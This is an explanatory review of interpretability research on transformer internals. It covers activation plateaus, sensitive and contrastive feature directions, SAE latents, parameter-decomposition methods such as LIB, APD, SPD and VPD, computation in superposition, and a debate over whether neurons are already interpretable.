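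Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation of activation patching, more accurate. The team tested it on 480 "John and Mary" prompts and found about the same errors with and without LayerNorm. Other non-linear parts of the transformer are probably responsible for most of the error, although Nanda had described LayerNorm as a particular problem for this method.

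Baroni and colleagues worked only on GPT-2 and left more recent models to future work. The amount of fine-tuning data needed grew more slowly than model size, which is encouraging, but the larger GPT-2 models needed a lot of resource-intensive adjustment to the training settings, and a newer architecture might need more.

### Activation plateaus

A model without LayerNorm is easier to break into units, but researchers still need to know which units to look for. Heimersheim moves an activation in a chosen direction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the output changes. He hopes the model will respond differently to directions it uses as features than to other directions.

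The idea comes from theoretical work on computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. Over many layers, the interference between overlapping features would grow out of control unless the network suppressed it. Small random changes to an activation should therefore have little effect. A change concentrated on one feature should overcome the suppression sooner than a change spread over thousands of features.

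In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested both predictions on GPT-2 small. Heimersheim ran the experiments and Mendel advised. They took the residual stream vector near the start of the model, at the last token of a ten-token text, and either added a growing multiple of a direction to the vector or rotated the vector towards the direction at constant length. They measured the change in the output with KL divergence.

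They found a plateau around real activations, a region within which changes barely alter the output. Rotating a real activation in a random direction had almost no effect until about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial vector, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. Moving a real activation towards another real one left the plateau sooner than moving it towards an artificial one. They used real activations as "poor man's feature directions", because the difference between two of them should consist of a limited number of features.

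Heimersheim warned that the results might have trivial explanations, and a few months later he helped find one for the second. The direction from activation a to activation b is b − a, so moving along it also subtracts part of a and weakens whatever the model was already representing. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two unrelated activations. With this change, real and artificial directions had nearly the same average effect. This removed most of the evidence that the model responds differently to real directions, though the plateaus remained.

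The same correction helped to explain why replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction had seemed to harm predictions far more than a random error of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim found that this was largely because the random errors had been unrealistic, though the result varied between layers. Individual SAE directions had more effect than completely random ones, but not always more than the improved baseline.

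### Stable regions and where they come from

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, including Heimersheim, studied what lies between two plateaus. They took the activations of two prompts after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 equally spaced steps. For example, Qwen2-0.5B follows "The house at the end of the street was very" with "quiet", but predicts "a" if "very" is replaced with "in". Between these prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a roughly constant rate.

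Janiak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the residual stream is divided into stable regions with different meanings, and that the "mist" and "dust" prompts share one. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with training and with model size, while randomly initialised models showed almost none. The team saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma. (Later experiments by Heimersheim and others did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.)

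In 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that create the plateaus. *Activation plateaus* reports that the plateaus get flatter and their boundaries sharper with each layer between the perturbation and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. They also repeated the basic experiment on the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. LayerNorm is therefore not necessary for plateaus, although the MLPs may have taken over a role it plays in the original model.

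None of this establishes that plateaus are a form of error correction. One reader of the 2024 report argued that its results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model works correctly and represents features as directions.

### Building activations from SAE latents

If SAE latents are the model's own units, it should be possible to build realistic activations from them. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, a paper from a LASR Labs project that Heimersheim mentored. Their simpler method replaced each latent active in a real activation with another that is active about equally often. A structured method also imitated the angles between the strongest latent and the others.

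They then moved real activations towards these synthetic ones in steps of 0.5 and recorded where the output changed fastest. The fastest change came after an average of 41.1 steps towards a real activation, 43.5 towards a structured synthetic one, 49.6 towards a simpler one and 52.5 towards a random vector. An activation is evidently more than a "bag of latents", since the relations between latents matter too.

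Part of the structured recipe's advantage arose because its targets were closer to the starting point, and the gap narrowed when the team adjusted for distance. All the directions also included the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim had criticised. In a second test, the team started from the synthetic activations and moved away from them. The plateaus were weaker than around real activations, even with the structured recipe, so its synthetic activations still lacked some property that affects the model's response.

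### Does the model privilege features?

By 2026, Heimersheim and his collaborators had better candidates for features. *Finding features in transformers*, a report of preliminary results that he co-wrote, uses contrastive directions. The researchers make each one from about thirty pairs of prompts that differ in a single concept, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin, by subtracting the average activation of one set from that of the other. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, perturbations along these directions left the plateau much sooner than perturbations along random ones. The random directions were differences between unrelated activations, which avoided the flaw in the 2024 report. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones, which the researchers consider evidence against SAEs finding a model's true features.

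However, a model can be sensitive to a direction that isn't a unit of its computation. Francisco Ferreira da Silva, whom Heimersheim mentored, developed a stricter test with him. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) compares each candidate direction with mixtures of two candidates. If the model computes with the pure directions, a mixture should need a larger perturbation to leave the plateau.

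For two directions, let x and y be the sizes of the push along each, measured in units of the push that would be enough on its own. The test fits the edge of the plateau with

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, the edge is a circle and a mixture works as well as a pure direction. With a larger p the edge bulges towards a square, and mixtures work less well. Superposition requires p above 2, because a response with p = 2 can't favour more directions than the space has dimensions.

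| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE latents | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Found by searching for a large effect (MELBO) | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Largest variation in the data (PCA) | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

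The result for contrastive directions held in five other models, and p fell back to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a pure direction does. If the edge were perfectly square, the push would have to be 41% larger.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that true features would have a higher p, because their candidates are only approximations. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was well above 2 for the exact features and fell as they rotated the direction away from those features. They put little weight on the specific values, because the toy network differs from a language model in many ways.

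SAE latents do better here than in the contrastive-directions experiments, but the earlier test measured how soon a perturbation along a direction leaves the plateau. The exponent removes that overall sensitivity and compares a direction only with its mixtures. The second test also used different latents, those most active across a general sample of text.

The exponent could have other explanations. For example, a model might return activations to a curved surface where normal activations lie, without correcting errors feature by feature. The difference between the candidates and the controls would still need explaining, but it would be weaker evidence for computation in superposition.

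The objection that true features may not lie in activation space also applies here. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose activations layer by layer are likely to find features of the activations rather than those the model computes with. Heimersheim replies that this counts mostly against methods that depend on a dataset. His reply works for the measurement, which records how the network responds rather than which patterns are common in text. It works less well for the candidate features, because contrastive directions come from chosen prompts and SAE latents come from a large sample of activations.

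Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to remove that dependence by searching for the directions with the highest p. In preliminary experiments, the search found directions that scored well but did not otherwise behave like features. Heimersheim says the metric is "not Goodhart-proof", meaning that it becomes unreliable when optimised for. A p above 2 thus seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. Parameter decomposition, another method for finding true features, starts from the model's weights instead.

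## Decomposing a network into the units it computes with

Heimersheim co-authored three papers in which a team at Apollo Research tried to find the units a network computes with. In the first two, the team looked for redundancy in the weights and tried to remove it. In the third, the team split the weights into parts.

### Weights that make no difference

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this degeneracy and argue that it hides a network's structure.

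Suppose two neurons have the same activation f on every training example, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 3 and 1. Its input from them is 3f + 1f = 4f. Weights of 4 and 0 would have the same effect, and so would 10 and −6. The original weights show two connections where one is enough. Rewriting them as 4 and 0 removes the second connection without changing the output on the training data.

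This degeneracy comes from linear dependence between activations. A second source of degeneracy is linear dependence between gradients. If later layers don't respond to some direction in a layer, the weights that write to that direction can change freely. A third source arises when two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, switch on for exactly the same examples. Researchers can then mix the two neurons' signals and undo the mixing in the next layer. The paper proves for a simple type of network that each degree of freedom from dependent activations or synchronised neurons lets researchers remove at least one interaction between adjacent layers.

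Bushnaq and colleagues also expect networks to divide into modules. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of degenerate models, predicts that training favours solutions with more degeneracy, meaning more freedom to change the weights without changing the loss. But changing one weight can remove the freedom to change another. If the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are zero, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. Parts of a network that don't interact can't restrict each other like this, so modular networks should have more degeneracy, all else being equal. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that all else may not be equal, since real networks might have far more non-modular solutions.

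### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned part of this theory into a method, LIB, for choosing new axes for each layer's activations. Lucius Bushnaq had started working on the theory before anyone else joined. Heimersheim led the analysis of one of the test models, ran the main experiments with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, and wrote most of the paper.

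LIB starts at the last layer and works backwards. In each earlier layer it does the following:

1. Find the principal components of the activations, which are the directions in which they vary most. Drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to equal variance.
2. Calculate, over many inputs, how strongly each feature in the next layer responds to small changes along each remaining direction.
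3. Rotate the axes to line up with the main patterns in those responses (the singular vectors of the matrix of gradients). Drop directions that barely affect the next layer and scale the others by their effect.

The team then measured the interactions between features in adjacent layers and drew them as a graph, which they hoped would be sparse, with few connections that matter. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which is roughly LIB without steps 2 and 3.

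One test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly what the features should look like. Across all five models, PCA produced about 14 features in the middle layer that were irrelevant to the output, while LIB produced 3. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in every model, but across the MLP in only three. Its features were not consistently closer to single frequencies than PCA's.

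LIB did better on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. It always needed fewer connections than PCA, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough to preserve one model's accuracy. It also isolated one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several directions. When the team set the value along this direction to one typical of the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation.

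On language models, LIB barely helped. In GPT-2 small, its first four directions encoded a token's position in the text, but PCA found much the same ones, and most of LIB's other directions made little sense. With either method, the team could cut 80 to 95% of the interactions in a layer before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB let them cut slightly more in some layers, but the remaining graph was still too dense to read.

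The likely cause is LIB's assumption that each layer has at most as many features as dimensions, which rules out superposition. The team made this assumption deliberately, to test the simpler hypothesis first.

### Splitting the weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components, each meant to carry out one mechanism. Heimersheim was one of three core contributors, with Braun and Bushnaq.

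Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. APD looks for a single component that contains all of those weights. Removing it should change the output when the network uses this fact and make no difference otherwise. The components must meet three requirements:

- **Faithful:** they add up to the original weights.
- **Minimal:** the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
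- **Simple:** each spans as few layers and as few independent directions as possible.

Training starts with a fixed number of components, each as large as the whole network, and repeats four steps:

1. Penalise the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
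3. Add up only the components with the largest contributions, run the network with those weights alone, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise the active components for complexity, which pushes each weight matrix in them towards low rank, meaning few independent directions.

The faithfulness requirement should protect APD from the feature splitting seen in SAEs, because APD's components have to add up to the network's weights however many there are. Braun and colleagues also suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination. This definition would base Heimersheim's "true features" on the network's weights.

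The team tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The first model stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, and APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6% too small. The second model had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. The third spread the same task over two layers. APD still found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

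APD was far too computationally demanding for real models. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case total memory use grows with the square of the network's size. It also needed careful tuning, particularly of the number of active components, which nobody would know in advance for a language model.

### From toy models to a language model

Two successors, neither with Heimersheim as an author, addressed these problems. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one matrices, which take little memory because each reads from one direction and writes to one other. It also dropped the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active components. Instead, a small network predicts how important each component is for a given input, and training then shrinks the components by random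 amounts, with those predicted to be unimportant shrinking the most. If the output changes, the prediction was wrong. SPD recovered the toy mechanisms at almost exactly the right size. It also showed that, in the model with 50 neurons, the matrix that writes the neurons' output back acts as one mechanism, which APD had wrongly split into about 100.

Random tests can miss harmful combinations. For example, two pieces might cancel out, so that removing both does nothing but removing only one changes the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unimportant pieces. When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, this version, VPD, produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model used an average of 205 at each token position. Many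 of the attention pieces spanned several heads and had recognisable roles, such as attending to the previous token.

The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the pieces.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
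| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the model loses much of its ability when only the pieces that VPD marks as important on a given input are used. The adversary can still break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The team argues that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

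VPD needed fewer active units for the same loss than transcoders, which imitate a layer with a large set of sparse latents. That advantage disappeared when the team trained both methods on the same objective, although VPD did better when the test differed from the training. Heimersheim expects VPD to beat SAEs because it seems more principled to him. When a post reported using parameter components to remove a model's ability to use German while preserving its other languages, he asked whether an SAE could have done the same.

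*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a newer variant that learns activation features and weight components together. The variant supervises them locally instead of relying partly on the final output, and the paper reports better decompositions in deeper and larger models.

### Do the parts add up?

Heimersheim has objected to the assumption he calls weight linearity, which underlies APD and SPD. Each component should be enough to carry out its own mechanism, and the components should add up to the original weights, but these two requirements can conflict in superposition.

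Take a network that stores three features in two dimensions, along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866).

One of its matrices multiplies every vector by 5, so it is 5 times the identity matrix I. A natural decomposition has one component per feature, 5vvᵀ, which measures how far the input points along v and writes five times that amount back along v. But the sum is too large:

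5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = 7.5 I.

The excess comes from the overlap between the directions. Given v₁ as input, the first component correctly returns 5v₁, but the other two also respond and together add 2.5v₁. Reducing each strength from 5 to 3⅓ makes the sum correct, but then the first component alone returns only 3⅓v₁ instead of 5v₁. Heimersheim could find no other decomposition that made sense.

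APD treats the whole matrix as a single component. SPD produced essentially the same result in a similar test, where Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted an identity matrix into a toy model of superposition. SPD found only as many pieces as the matrix had dimensions, no matter how many features passed through it.

That is a reasonable description of the algorithm, because the matrix does the same thing to every feature. Braun and colleagues say that components are better thought of as steps in an algorithm than as representations of the input. It is less satisfying for someone looking for features. Researchers can't learn anything about the three features by decomposing this matrix, so they would have to find them from other parts of the network that treat them differently. Transcoders avoid the conflict by dropping the requirement that components add up to the original matrix. Heimersheim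 points out that their components would add up to a much larger one.

### More functions than neurons

Language models may face the same problem as APD's second toy model. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to respond to the combination of "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport". A ReLU neuron can detect that two inputs x and y are both 1 by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), but a model that used one neuron for every such combination would soon run out of neurons. Heimersheim thinks that most memorisation in language models is probably computation in superposition. Each neuron would help compute many functions, and the model would read each function's result from a group of neurons. Errors in individual neurons can average out if the groups are large and few inputs are active at once.

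The toy model seemed to do something like this. It received 100 inputs and had to return x + ReLU(x) for each input x. It had only 50 neurons, so the naive solution was to compute 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained model achieved a lower loss than that. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

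Their caution was justified. Heimersheim and three co-authors investigated the model in a study that first circulated in 2025, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The model carries its inputs through the residual stream along random directions that overlap slightly, so each output picks up traces of the other inputs. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of these traces. In effect, their target is

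y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is an unintended matrix that mixes the inputs. The model's advantage over the naive solution grew with the size of M and vanished without it. The neurons also concentrated on the 50 strongest directions of M. A simpler solution that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone showed the same pattern of losses, although it did not match the trained model.

APD did reproduce how the neurons contributed to each output, so its result on this model still shows that it can separate overlapping computations, but no longer shows that it can handle computation in superposition.

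*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a version that probably does compute in superposition. This version has no residual connection, which sets M to zero, so any substantial gain over the naive solution has to come from superposition. The model still learned the naive solution with the usual squared error (L² loss), but not with L⁴ loss, which raises each error to the fourth power and so penalizes large errors more heavily.

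For example, suppose the naive solution has an error of 0 on half the functions and 1 on the others, while a superposed solution has an error of 0.75 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the naive solution and 0.56 for the superposed one, so the naive solution has the lower L² loss. The averages of the fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.32, so the superposed solution has the lower L⁴ loss. Language models train on cross-entropy loss instead, so the experiment shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that it does so in a language model.

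### Are neurons enough?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, where much of the VPD team works, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these decompositions are unnecessary. Cammarata claims that neurons are already understandable units and that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image model with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and data, and reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of unrelated ones. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the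 positive and negative sides of a neuron) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the chosen thresholds.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

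Heimersheim accepts that neurons may be more interpretable than people thought, and that researchers need to get better at interpreting them. He also likes recursive generalization as an explanation of how a neuron's history shapes its meaning. For example, a neuron that first represents meadows might later help represent dogs, because people often photograph dogs in meadows. But he doubts the broader theory of learning that Cammarata builds on recursive generalization.

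His main disagreement is about whether neurons are enough. Language models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he sees no way for them to do this if each neuron has only one meaning. The argument is strong if the count is right, but it is hard to say how many of a model's computations are independent.

He is also unconvinced by experiments that retrain a layer with as few as 10 neurons and find no superposition. Computation in superposition works well only with large numbers of neurons, so he would not have expected it there.

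Another worry is that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues had run into this problem with directions in GPT-2 small during the Local Interaction Basis project. One direction responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but they found that neither pattern explained the texts that activated it moderately. Cammarata considers weak activations less important. Heimersheim is withholding some judgement until the technical paper appears.

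A reader of Heimersheim's comments questioned whether the distinction between one meaning and several is real. Cat faces and car fronts might both fit a category such as "two circles above a line", which is unusual for humans but not invalid. If so, the 90% figure partly measures how closely the model's categories match ours.
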